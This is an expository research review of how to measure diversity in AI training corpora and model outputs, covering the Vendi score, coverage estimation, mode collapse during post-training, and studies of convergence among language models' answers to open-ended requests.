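Ten identical texts have one eigenvalue of 1 and nine of 0, which gives a Vendi Score of 1. Ten texts with nothing in common have ten eigenvalues of 0.1, which gives a score of 10. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, a 2023 follow-up, extends the method to other orders. It recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for detecting rare items and the infinite order for detecting duplicates.

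Rao's entropy and the Vendi score can rank the same collections differently. For example, articles might be placed on a political scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), with the similarity of two articles defined as 1 minus the distance between them. One collection has four different articles, at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Another has two copies of an article at 0 and two copies of an article at 1. Rao's entropy gives an effective number of 1.7 for the first collection and 2.0 for the second, while the Vendi score gives 2.7 and 2.0. The Vendi score ranks the four different articles as more diverse, which is surely closer to what people mean by a range of views.

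Both measures depend on how the auditor scores similarity. A program that counts shared words would give a high score to "the minister resigned" and "the minister has not resigned", but might give a low score to two paraphrases of one fact. Many researchers use embedding similarity, in which a model turns each text into a list of numbers and a formula scores how close the lists are. This recognises paraphrases better, but it can also give high scores to texts that share only a topic or a format. If a program assigns a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0 to every pair among ten equally common sources, the Vendi score falls from 10 to 5.3 and the effective number based on Rao's entropy falls from 10 to 1.8.

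Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend repeating such calculations with several embedding models. *Decomposition of the Leinster-Cobbold Diversity Index* (Chen and Grinfeld, 2022) shows how to separate the contributions of the number of kinds, their evenness and their similarity, which helps explain why a score is low. An auditor could use this breakdown to tell a corpus with few publishers from one whose many publishers all reprint the same news agency.

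### How much a sample has missed

Auditors work with samples because they cannot compare every pair of pages in a corpus of billions, and a model can produce new answers indefinitely. A larger sample nearly always contains more kinds of page or answer, so measured diversity depends partly on sample size. Taking samples of equal size addresses this but makes diverse sources look less diverse than they are.

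Suppose one model chooses at random among 100 equally likely claims and another among 200. The second model is twice as diverse. But if an auditor draws 100 claims from each, the expected number of distinct claims is about 63 for the first model and 79 for the second, only about a quarter more, because the sample captures most of the first model's claims but a much smaller share of the second's.

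Ecologists correct for this with coverage. Coverage is the share of the full distribution that belongs to kinds already in the sample. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good discovered that one can estimate it from the sample alone. Their estimate was 1 minus the proportion of items whose kind appeared only once, because many one-off finds suggest that more remains to be found. Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, use a more accurate version, where n is the sample size, f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ is the number seen twice:

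C = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 claims, counting repeats, and finds that 200 distinct claims appear once and 50 appear twice. The last fraction is 199,800/199,900, or nearly 1, so coverage is about 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, or 80%. The next claim from the same source has roughly a 20% chance of being new.

This doesn't mean that the auditor has found 80% of the distinct claims. The missing 20% of the distribution could consist of 200 moderately rare claims or 200,000 extremely rare ones, and it may be impossible to tell which from the sample. Chao and colleagues explain that this is why coverage is much easier to estimate than the total number of kinds. Very rare kinds make up little of the distribution, however many there are.

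Once the auditor knows each sample's coverage, downsampling can make a comparison fairer. The auditor removes items at random from the better-covered samples until all have the same coverage. In the two-model example, a sample of 100 claims from the narrower model and 200 from the broader one would each have coverage of about 63%. They would contain about 63 and 127 distinct claims, which recovers the true ratio of two to one.

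Chao and Jost show how much this can matter with beetles from two tropical forest sites. A sample from young, regrown forest contained 976 beetles of 140 species, while a sample from old forest contained 237 beetles of 112 species. They expected 237 beetles from the regrown forest to include only 70 species, fewer than the old forest's 112. But 237 beetles gave 85% coverage of the regrown forest and only 65% of the old one. At 65% coverage, a sample from the regrown forest would contain just 56 beetles of about 31 species. The old forest had 1.6 times as many species as the regrown forest at equal sample size, and 3.6 times as many at equal coverage.

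The same method works for claims, and Wright and colleagues used it to compare language models with one another. With text, errors in sorting claims affect coverage as well as diversity. If the software had failed to recognise 50 of the 200 one-off claims as paraphrases of common claims, there would really be only 150 one-off claims and coverage would be 85%. Claims in the same document also tend to come in groups, so an auditor learns less from 1,000 claims in ten long articles than from 1,000 claims in 1,000 articles. Coverage also refers only to the source the auditor sampled. A sample could cover 99% of what one model produces about Bengaluru's lakes and contain nothing that the Neeruganti elders know.

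### Whether a score measures diversity at all

Many researchers have not yet got as far as choosing between these formulas. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their makers presented as more diverse, and found that only 52.9% came with an explicit justification of the need for diverse data. Definitions also varied. One dataset with "diverse" weather had nine types, and another had three. A Twitter collection drew on six English-speaking countries, all Western, and left out places such as Botswana and Singapore.

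Estève and colleagues found similar confusion among researchers who work on language. They collected 308 recent papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title, and only about 60% of these measured diversity. Those that did used about 80 measures under more than 100 names, and sometimes gave different measures the same name. The most common approach was counting kinds (78 papers), followed by averaging the differences between pairs (52). Only three papers used a pure measure of balance. This is a serious gap for the study of monoculture, because much of the worry is that a few sources or models have too large a share. A count of kinds would not show this, and neither would an average over pairs unless the researcher weighted each source by its share.

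Some popular scores do not reliably rise with variety. The type-token ratio, for example, is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. A long book uses far more distinct words than a short news item, but it usually has a lower ratio because it repeats common words like "the" thousands of times.

Measurement theory, which psychologists and other social scientists use to check questionnaires, provides ways to test a score. Zhao and colleagues apply three of them to datasets. A reliable method gives similar results when someone repeats the collection, unless the source has changed. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same quality agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not track unrelated qualities, so a score for the diversity of claims should not rise just because one set of answers is longer or has livelier wording.

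*Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) mentions three further requirements from earlier work: monotonicity, uniqueness and continuity. Roughly, monotonicity means that a score should rise when items become more different, uniqueness that it should fall when a copy replaces a distinct item, and continuity that it should change only slightly when the data change slightly. Rao's entropy fails the uniqueness test in the political scale example, where replacing the two moderate articles with copies of the extreme ones raised the score. Averages over pairs of texts have the same weakness, and they are among the most common measures in the survey by Estève and colleagues.

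An auditor can also test a measure on sets of texts whose diversity is known. Ten paraphrases of one report should score close to 1, and ten reports with no facts in common should score close to 10. A measure that gives both sets a 4 is useless for an audit.

### Why accuracy belongs next to diversity

If ten assistants are asked when a poet was born, the effective number of answers is 1 if they all give the correct year and 10 if each invents a different one. Estève and colleagues note that factual questions call for precision, and therefore little diversity, while storytelling calls for variety and surprise.

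Errors can quickly raise a diversity score, because an event usually has one correct date and any number of wrong ones. Falsehoods also tend to look like rare knowledge, since a story that one website made up will appear nowhere else. This matters for corpora because many reputable news outlets now block AI crawlers and most misinformation sites do not. A corpus that lost one good newspaper and gained a hundred fake ones would contain more domains and probably more distinct claims. Using size as a measure of diversity has similar risks. Zhao and colleagues criticise dataset makers who assume that a bigger collection must be more diverse, and cite evidence that larger datasets contained more offensive content.

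Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score with a measure of quality. Some researchers combine diversity and quality in one number, but then readers cannot tell whether a higher score came from new knowledge or fewer mistakes. It is clearer to check a random sample of claims, report how many are false, and calculate diversity among the accurate ones.

The check can itself be narrow, though. A fact-checker who relied on encyclopedias and large newspapers would find no support for much unwritten local knowledge, and would have found none for Aristarchus in the centuries when astronomers neglected his work. An audit should distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that nobody has been able to check. Otherwise, dropping everything outside the mainstream could improve a corpus's accuracy score.

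### Similar compared with what?

An average similarity of 0.8 can be judged high or low only against a baseline, which is the similarity to expect if nothing were wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues say that a similarity threshold without a baseline "is not a measurement".

The choice makes a large difference in their figures. The median similarity between two answers was about 0.11 when models answered unrelated questions, and between 0.70 and 0.72 when they answered the same question with different ideas. Answers to the same question share a subject, a vocabulary and often a format, all of which raise the score even if the ideas differ.

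The similarity that an embedding model assigns to different ideas also affects effective numbers such as the Vendi score. If ten answers contain ten different ideas but the model gives every pair a similarity of 0.7, the Vendi score is only 3.2. An auditor who compared that with the theoretical maximum of 10 would wrongly report a severe lack of diversity. The fair comparison is between the observed score and the 3.2 that ten different ideas would produce with the same model.

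The choice of baseline depends on what the auditor wants to know. Comparing a corpus with an earlier version of itself shows whether it has narrowed. Comparing a model's answers with people's answers to the same question shows whether the model offers less variety than the writers it might replace. Comparing them with web search results, as Wright and colleagues do, shows whether readers would have found more claims by searching the web. For languages, an auditor could compare each language's share of the text with its share of the world's speakers. The samples must also be comparable. Fifty answers from one model are comparable with one answer from each of fifty people only if the auditor wants to know what happens when fifty people consult the same model.

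A baseline can show that one set of sources is narrower than another, but calling it too narrow requires a further reason. Even if printed newspapers were just as concentrated thirty years ago, that would not prove that the concentration was healthy then or is healthy now. Estève and colleagues draw on the philosopher Sarkar to argue that the reason for wanting diversity should determine the measure. If the aim is to prevent everyone from making the same mistake, the shares of the most popular models matter most. If the aim is to preserve rare knowledge, the audit needs orders close to 0 and good coverage of the least common claims.

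### What a usable audit would report

Estève and colleagues propose a set of questions for any paper that measures diversity, including why the researchers want more of it, what they counted, and how they measured the distance between kinds. Together with the advice on sampling and validity, their questions suggest what an audit of a corpus should contain:

- The purpose of the audit, and the harm that a low score would indicate.
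- The version of the corpus, and whether the auditor examined it before or after filtering. If the developer used some sources more heavily in training, the shares should reflect that.
- The items and kinds, with the rules for sorting them. Domains, owners, languages and claims each deserve a separate score, because a corpus can be varied in one and narrow in another.
- The number of kinds, the Hill-Shannon diversity, the inverse Simpson index and the largest share.
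- A score that allows for similarity, with the similarity function named, results from at least two embedding models, and tests on known copies and known differences.
- Sample sizes and coverage, and comparisons at equal coverage. Each estimate should have a margin of error, which the auditor can obtain by repeating the calculation on many random resamples.
- The proportions of sampled claims that are accurate, false and impossible to check.
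- At least one baseline, chosen before the auditor sees the results.

Outsiders could already do most of this for open corpora such as FineWeb or Common Corpus. For the leading companies' models, even the domain list in the EU form would not be enough. It covers only the top 10% of crawled domain names, and calculating an effective number also requires each domain's share of the training text.

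## How training narrows what a model says

A model can learn many good answers to a question from its training data and may still give most users the same one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was told how often to give each possible answer and then replied 200 times. Whenever the instructions called for a mix of answers, a single answer made up more than 94% of the replies. Researchers call this concentration on a few outputs mode collapse.

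### From many possible words to one answer

Pretraining teaches a model how often different words follow a given text, so the model still produces rare patterns, though less often than common ones. If writers in the corpus chose among three possible next words 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a well-trained model assigns them roughly those probabilities. Any one user will probably get the first word, but across thousands of users all three will appear about as often as they do in the corpus.

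The settings that control how a model picks words can make unlikely words rarer or exclude them. One setting, temperature (T), raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the shares in the example become 78%, 20% and 2%. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable words, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. With a total of 85%, the third word in the example can never appear.

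Such cut-offs exist because a model's vocabulary contains thousands of words that would make no sense in a given place. Suppose ten suitable words share 99% of the probability equally, and 10,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 1% equally. If a user raises the temperature from 1 to 1.5 to get more variety, the chance of an unsuitable word rises from 1% to 32%.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied this trade-off in 14 models. As an example, they cite GPT-5.5, which repeatedly named Valparaíso, Chile, when asked for a random city. In one test they tried possible next words one at a time, let the model complete each text, and had a second model judge whether the result made sense. Many good words, meaning those that led to sensible texts, ranked far down the list among bad ones, so no cut-off could separate the two. When the researchers restricted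 the first two choices to good words, the average difference between answers was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cut-off, although results varied widely. The model could already produce more varied answers than the usual settings brought out. Small losses also multiply over a long text. If a cut-off removes a fifth of the good continuations at each of ten steps, only about 11% of the good texts remain possible.

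### What post-training adds

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) introduced the term "generative monoculture" for model output that is less varied than the training data for the same task. To test for it, a researcher chooses an attribute, such as how positive a book review is, and compares how much it varies in human texts and in the model's texts.

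Researchers took 742 books from the review site Goodreads, with ten human reviews of each, and had several models write up to ten reviews of the same books. A classifier then scored each review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

| Reviewer | Books with an average score above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 after pretraining only | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 trained further on example answers) | 44.7% |
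| Llama 2 Chat (trained further with human ratings) | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The model that had only been pretrained was almost as critical as people were, which suggests that most of the narrowing happened after pretraining. The comparison cannot show which later step was responsible, because different teams trained Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat on different material. Wu and colleagues also had to assume that the training data included the Goodreads reviews or similar ones.

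A second test compared correct solutions to 100 easy programming problems. A plagiarism detector found no overlap among the human programs but a great deal among those from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The narrowing had benefits here, since the models' programs were more than twice as likely to be correct as people's and generally ran faster. The danger is that many companies could end up with the same security flaw.

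Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to isolate the effect of alignment, which they define as training on ratings from people or other models. They compared five pairs of small models that differed mainly in whether they had this training. In one task, each of 150 simulated people named a colour twice for each of 199 words. Asking twice separates real differences between individuals from random variation. Two people have different concepts of "fame" if one always links it with gold and the other with red, but they may have the same concept if both switch between the two colours.

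Real people scored 15.82 on the resulting measure of difference in the colour task, and every model scored far lower. Alignment lowered the models' scores by only about 0.5. The other task asked, for instance, whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. In that task, alignment reduced the estimated probability that a simulated population held more than one concept of a thing by about 8 percentage points. Both effects were statistically significant, but alignment cannot explain the whole gap between models and people, because the unaligned models also scored well below people on colours.

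### Why ratings favour the familiar

One explanation of mode collapse is that the people who rate answers prefer familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this preference in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same prompt and the same correctness score, and used the probability that a base model (one with pretraining only) assigned to each answer as a measure of how typical it was. Raters tended to score the more typical answer as more helpful.

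Zhang and colleagues describe the reward that a model learns to pursue as:

reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

The number α, which measures the preference for typical text, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07. This does not prove that familiarity itself caused the higher ratings, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or tone, and the clearer one may also be more predictable.

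If the preference is real, its effect follows from the usual training method, which maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Among answers of equal true quality, the optimal model raises each base-model probability to the power 1 + α/β, where α is the strength of the preference, and rescales. If α equals β, the power is 2, and shares of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%, as they did at a temperature of 0.5. If α is four times β, the power is 5 and the most common answer takes 97%. A slight preference among raters can therefore nearly eliminate answers that they consider equally correct.

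Training could cause collapse even if the ratings were unbiased. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the goal of maximising average reward. A model achieves the highest average by always giving the highest-scoring answer, even if the runner-up is nearly as good. The penalty for moving away from the base model only limits this effect. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1 and one joke scores half a point more than another, training multiplies the odds of the model telling the higher-scoring joke rather than the other by about 148 (e⁵). The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that a model gives good answers in proportion to their rewards.

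### Where variety is lost, and how much of it was error

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of diversity stage by stage in Olmo 3, whose developers published the intermediate versions. It covers 15 tasks and measures the average difference between the embeddings of 16 answers to each prompt.

The "Think" version of Olmo 3 first learned from 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which removed 62% of the base model's variety. The "Instruct" version started from this narrowed model but learned from a wider range of examples, and after that stage its variety was 38% below the base model's. It lost a further 23 percentage points when it trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The two versions ended up with similar shares of the original variety, 38% and 34%. The choice of example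 answers can therefore narrow a model more than training on ratings does.

Versions trained only on automatic rewards, without either stage, kept 93% of the variety on average. But they solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only, because wrong answers had supplied some of the lost variety. Less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Stories have no correct answer. The effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although an AI judge preferred the later models' stories more than 97% of the time.

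Users might not notice the change, because the variety of words held steady or rose while the variety of meanings fell. Agreement among a model's answers could also mislead them. On questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, choosing the most frequent of 16 answers gave worse results than taking a single answer, because the models' answers had converged on the misconception.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) argues that models already have a latent tendency to converge after pretraining. With suitable prompts, base models behaved like assistants and converged on the same preferred outputs, so training on example answers may reveal and strengthen this tendency. If so, base models' outputs vary partly because the models treat a prompt as text to continue in any direction, and changing post-training may not be enough to restore useful variety.

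Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, dispute that collapse is inherent in language models. They divide the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. By the inverse Simpson index, a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people. On three large public opinion surveys, three of the four small models they tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, the models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some were more varied than people. Further training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

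Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap in matching probability cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly the model predicts the human distribution. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore be about as varied as they are. This result applies to imitation, and Skobelev and colleagues accept that training on preferences, which commercial assistants go through, can narrow a model however much data it uses.

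### Which topics disappear

None of these scores shows what people would stop hearing about. *Narrowing the Horizon* shows this for climate change. It asked eight families of open models, before and after post-training, for the best or most promising solution to the climate crisis, using 64 wordings and repeating each 50 times. It then sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

After post-training, renewable energy and energy efficiency became much more prominent in models' answers, while social and political change and alternative economic systems became less prominent. The odds that a large post-trained model mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times those for a smaller base model. For example, if the base model mentioned it in 20% of answers, the post-trained model would mention it in about 92%. Part of this difference came from model size, but post-training also had a clear effect among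 models of similar size.

The same happened with questions about poverty and homelessness. The odds of mentioning universal basic income rose about 27-fold, and the odds of mentioning reform of landlords' practices fell about 22-fold.

These prompts asked for one-sentence answers, so the models had to leave things out. A user who asked for ten solutions might well see the missing topics, and renewable energy may deserve its place at the top. But a voter who asks the short question will rarely learn that some people regard the problem as political. The preferred answers also change between generations of models. Post-training made nuclear power less prominent in the open models, but newer models from leading developers, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku, mentioned it much more often.

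### Why different companies' models may converge

Mode collapse within each model can push models towards a monoculture or away from one, depending on whether they already favour the same answers. Suppose two models both assign 60%, 30% and 10% to the same three answers. Their independent replies will match 46% of the time. If post-training raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results to sum to 100%, the replies will match 94% of the time, even though neither developer copied the other. But if one of the models instead starts with 30% on the first answer and 60% on the second, the same sharpening reduces matches from 37% to 6%.

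Shared sources are an obvious reason that models give similar answers, since many developers begin with Common Crawl. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* supports this indirectly by tracing convergence to pretraining. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on overlapping and separate corpora and compare their answers.

Developers also train models on each other's output. Olmo 3 learned from models by Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra discloses training on text from other companies' models. Karouzos and colleagues showed that the choice of teacher models affects how varied a model's answers are, but they did not measure whether Olmo came to resemble its teachers. Jiang and colleagues warn that mixing output from several teachers will add little diversity if the teachers already give similar answers.

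Similar ratings could have the same effect even if companies never shared data. The preference for typical text in HelpSteer appeared with base models from two developers, Meta's Llama and Zhipu's GLM, so raters at rival companies may well reward the same familiar answers. AI judges could strengthen this tendency. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that they favour text they can easily predict, as well as models related to them by training data or lineage. Similar written guidelines for raters are another plausible cause, but testing this would require companies' internal instructions and ratings.

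A more optimistic explanation, often called the Platonic representation hypothesis, is that better models approach one representation of the world because they all learn about the same world. Researchers test it by checking whether things with similar internal representations in one model also have similar representations in others. Even strong evidence for the hypothesis would not explain why models give the same answers to open questions, since two people with the same knowledge of the world can still name different cities when asked for a random one.

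Model outputs can converge because an answer is true or because of habit. Every model names Canberra as the capital of Australia because it is the capital. But no fact requires a story that opens with "Without a goodbye" to continue with a woman named Elara vanishing from her bed, as all three stories did in an example from Zhang and colleagues. Models also agree on popular misconceptions, so researchers cannot rely on agreement to identify true answers and have to check them against evidence that does not come from models.

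### Ways to restore variety

Developers can reward variety during training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called Darling. The model generates eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier trained on human judgements groups those that mean the same thing. Each answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. Darling multiplies this score by a quality score, so an answer scores highest when it is both good and different from the others.

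The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The quality column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, and the last column gives the number of answers per prompt that differ in meaning. DivPO is an earlier method that treats the most unusual of the good answers as the preferred one.

| Training | Quality | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
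| Original assistant | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Rewards for quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Darling did not reduce quality here, possibly because varied attempts help a model discover better answers during training. However, it requires access to the model and an additional classifier. AI judges can also miss things that annoy people. In one example, a user wanted the name of a single shop for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70B model replied "Amazon" all four times. After training with Darling, it suggested three different shops in four replies but added a long justification each time.

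Users who cannot retrain a model can get more varied answers by changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which asks for, for example, five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. They reason that a model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, while a request for a distribution typically produces a varied list. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompts. In poems by Tulu, a 70-billion-parameter model, it preserved about 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for direct requests. It maintained factual accuracy and safety, but the basic version lowered writing quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, and very long lists lowered it further.

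Asking for probabilities may add little variety. People rated the variety of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 when the prompt asked for five jokes, and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. The difference was larger for poems, which averaged 2.07 without probabilities and 2.39 with them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling performed about the same as a plain request for all possible answers, or slightly worse. The method also aims to recover the pretraining distribution, so it can bring back neglected answers from the web but not knowledge that was never online.

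Persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person, are less reliable. They reduced the share of books with almost uniformly positive reviews from 82.1% to 58.1% for Llama 2 Chat, but only from 100% to 97.6% for GPT-4. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a model answered opinion questions in the role of different people, and 57 of 100 combinations of person and question produced the same answer all 50 times. A single persona stands for many people who would disagree, so its answers should vary even though one real person's might not. Murthy and colleagues got more variety by putting an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, or even its scrambled words, before the question, but most of this variation did not resemble the structured differences between people.

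Prompts can also change how a model reaches its answer. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model reason in several languages broadened the cultural knowledge and values in its answers. In the climate study, asking models to brainstorm very different solutions before answering brought back some of the neglected topics, but economic and social alternatives remained rare and clean transport became less prominent. ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, stayed closest to the range of the base models, but it also neglected alternative economic systems. Extending this approach would require building and maintaining a specialised model for every subject.

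## How similar models' answers to open questions are

A request for a slogan or a metaphor has no correct answer, so accuracy cannot explain why two models would give similar replies. In the Artificial Hivemind study, Jiang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 37,426 short English messages written by real users from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to select those with many reasonable answers. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 requests. About 58% are for creative writing and 15% are for ideas. The rest include requests for explanations and questions about what would happen in an imaginary situation.

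The researchers gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and described the results for 25 in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, settings that allow fairly varied wording. The researchers then used an OpenAI embedding model to measure how similar the answers were.

Individual models often gave similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. For 79% of model-request combinations, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Min-p, a way of choosing words designed to increase variety, made the very highest scores rarer, but 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

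Pairs of different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, scored 0.81. Asked to describe slim iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two other models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, but both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so this is weak evidence of similarity between rival companies' models.

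Another test pooled 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, and selected the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model had a distinctive way of answering.

The study also collected 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. People often disagreed about which answer was better. AI judges and reward models, which score answers during training, matched the average human rating less closely when people disagreed or considered the answers about equally good. Training on such scores could therefore teach a model to favour one of several answers that people like equally.

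### Why different ideas can look alike to an embedding model

Developers train most embedding models for search. Someone who searches for metaphors about time should find both "time is a river" and "time is a thief", so a good search model represents both phrases with similar lists of numbers. A shared subject and format raise their similarity score further.

A simplified calculation shows how much a shared request can raise the similarity score. Suppose that 70% of an answer's embedding (strictly, of its squared length) reflects the request and 30% reflects the writer's idea. Two answers with unrelated ideas would then have a similarity of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If their ideas were half alike, the score would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Scores would run from 0.7 for unrelated ideas to 1 for identical ones, so a score of 0.8 would mean that the ideas were only one-third alike.

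Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers with different ideas, which is close to the similarity in this example, although real embeddings do not divide so neatly. They used the answers of 43 models from the original study and identified different ideas in two ways, by grouping the embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5 read the text. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

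This explains only part of the result. In the original study, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with min-p sampling, roughly two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Models therefore do repeat ideas, but less than a comparison with unrelated requests suggests. The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is also hard to interpret. If answers from different models were completely interchangeable, the expected count would be about 22, but nobody has worked out what it would be for 25 truly varied writers.

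Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, checked embedding scores against people's judgements of 90 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat. One pair scored 0.85, yet people rated its overall similarity only 2 out of 5. Across all pairs, embedding scores correlated at 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, while a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61. Embedding scores had no significant relationship with people's ratings of similarity in form, such as length and use of lists.

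Qiu and colleagues still found a lot of shared content when they used the better method, sentence matching. They compared 18 models on 279 requests, and answers from different models were only 22% further apart than answers from the same model. The models differed far more in how they opened and closed their answers, which affects how varied the answers seem to a reader more than it affects the range of ideas available.

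### One dominant metaphor and many rare ones

In the most famous result of the Artificial Hivemind study, Jiang and colleagues mapped 1,250 AI-generated metaphors about time in two dimensions and found a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and added eleven other topics, such as love, travel and food.

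They found the map misleading. Flattening an embedding to two dimensions kept only 25% to 41% of the variation. In the full data, three methods of finding groups identified at least four groups on every topic, and often more than twenty. Claude Fable 5 then noted what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some models offered several metaphors in one answer. Other comparisons included glaciers, candles and calligraphers.

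The shared answers from the original study showed the same pattern more strongly. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%.

The description of two clusters was wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more varied. Among the 617 answers in the newer experiment that settled on one metaphor, a river accounted for 85.1%. The effective number of metaphors was 1.86, so these answers were less varied than two equal clusters would have been. If two users each received one of the 750 answers at random, the chance that both got a river would be about 65% (0.805 × 0.805).

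Of the 12 topics, time produced the most repetitive answers within individual models and the third most repetitive across the whole group. This example therefore doesn't show that models rely as heavily on one image when they write about friendship or food.

The rare metaphors show that the models can already produce alternatives. But many of these metaphors came from five models that tended to offer several options in one answer, so a user of one of the other ten models might see far fewer of them.

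### What Jiang and colleagues have changed

The current version of the Artificial Hivemind paper makes narrower claims than the first, which stated that the answers about time "form just two primary clusters". The new caption describes two "visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", which is a claim about the plot rather than the ideas, though an appendix still mentions a "river/weaver" dichotomy.

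The conclusion about remedies has changed too. Jiang and colleagues originally called for "more generalizable solutions" in training, after min-p had failed to remove the repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that one method's failure is weak evidence about others, especially since human evaluations by min-p's inventors had not shown that it increased variety. Jiang and colleagues now describe methods that work without retraining as "an important part of the solution" and training as another crucial part.

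The current text also acknowledges that answers to unrelated requests are "not a matched baseline" for answers to the same request. It keeps the similarity figures, the title and the warning about long-term safety risks.

### How models compare with people

These results don't show whether models' answers are less varied than people's. Models that favour comparing time to a river might be copying human writers, who have used the comparison since ancient times. Schaeffer and colleagues trace it to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Testing whether models vary less than people requires giving both the same task.

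In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. In the Alternative Uses Task, participants listed creative uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of trousers. In Forward Flow, they started with a word such as "candle" or "snow" and repeatedly wrote the next word that came to mind. In the Divergent Association Task, they listed ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. The main comparison included only seven models, one from each developer, so that similarities between models from the same developer would not exaggerate the result.

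Individual models did about as well as people, scoring slightly higher for originality on two tests and slightly lower on Forward Flow. But the models' answers differed much less from one another than people's did. The table shows the average distance between two participants' answers, where 0 means identical.

| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses Task | 0.459 | 0.738 |
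| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.665 | 0.819 |

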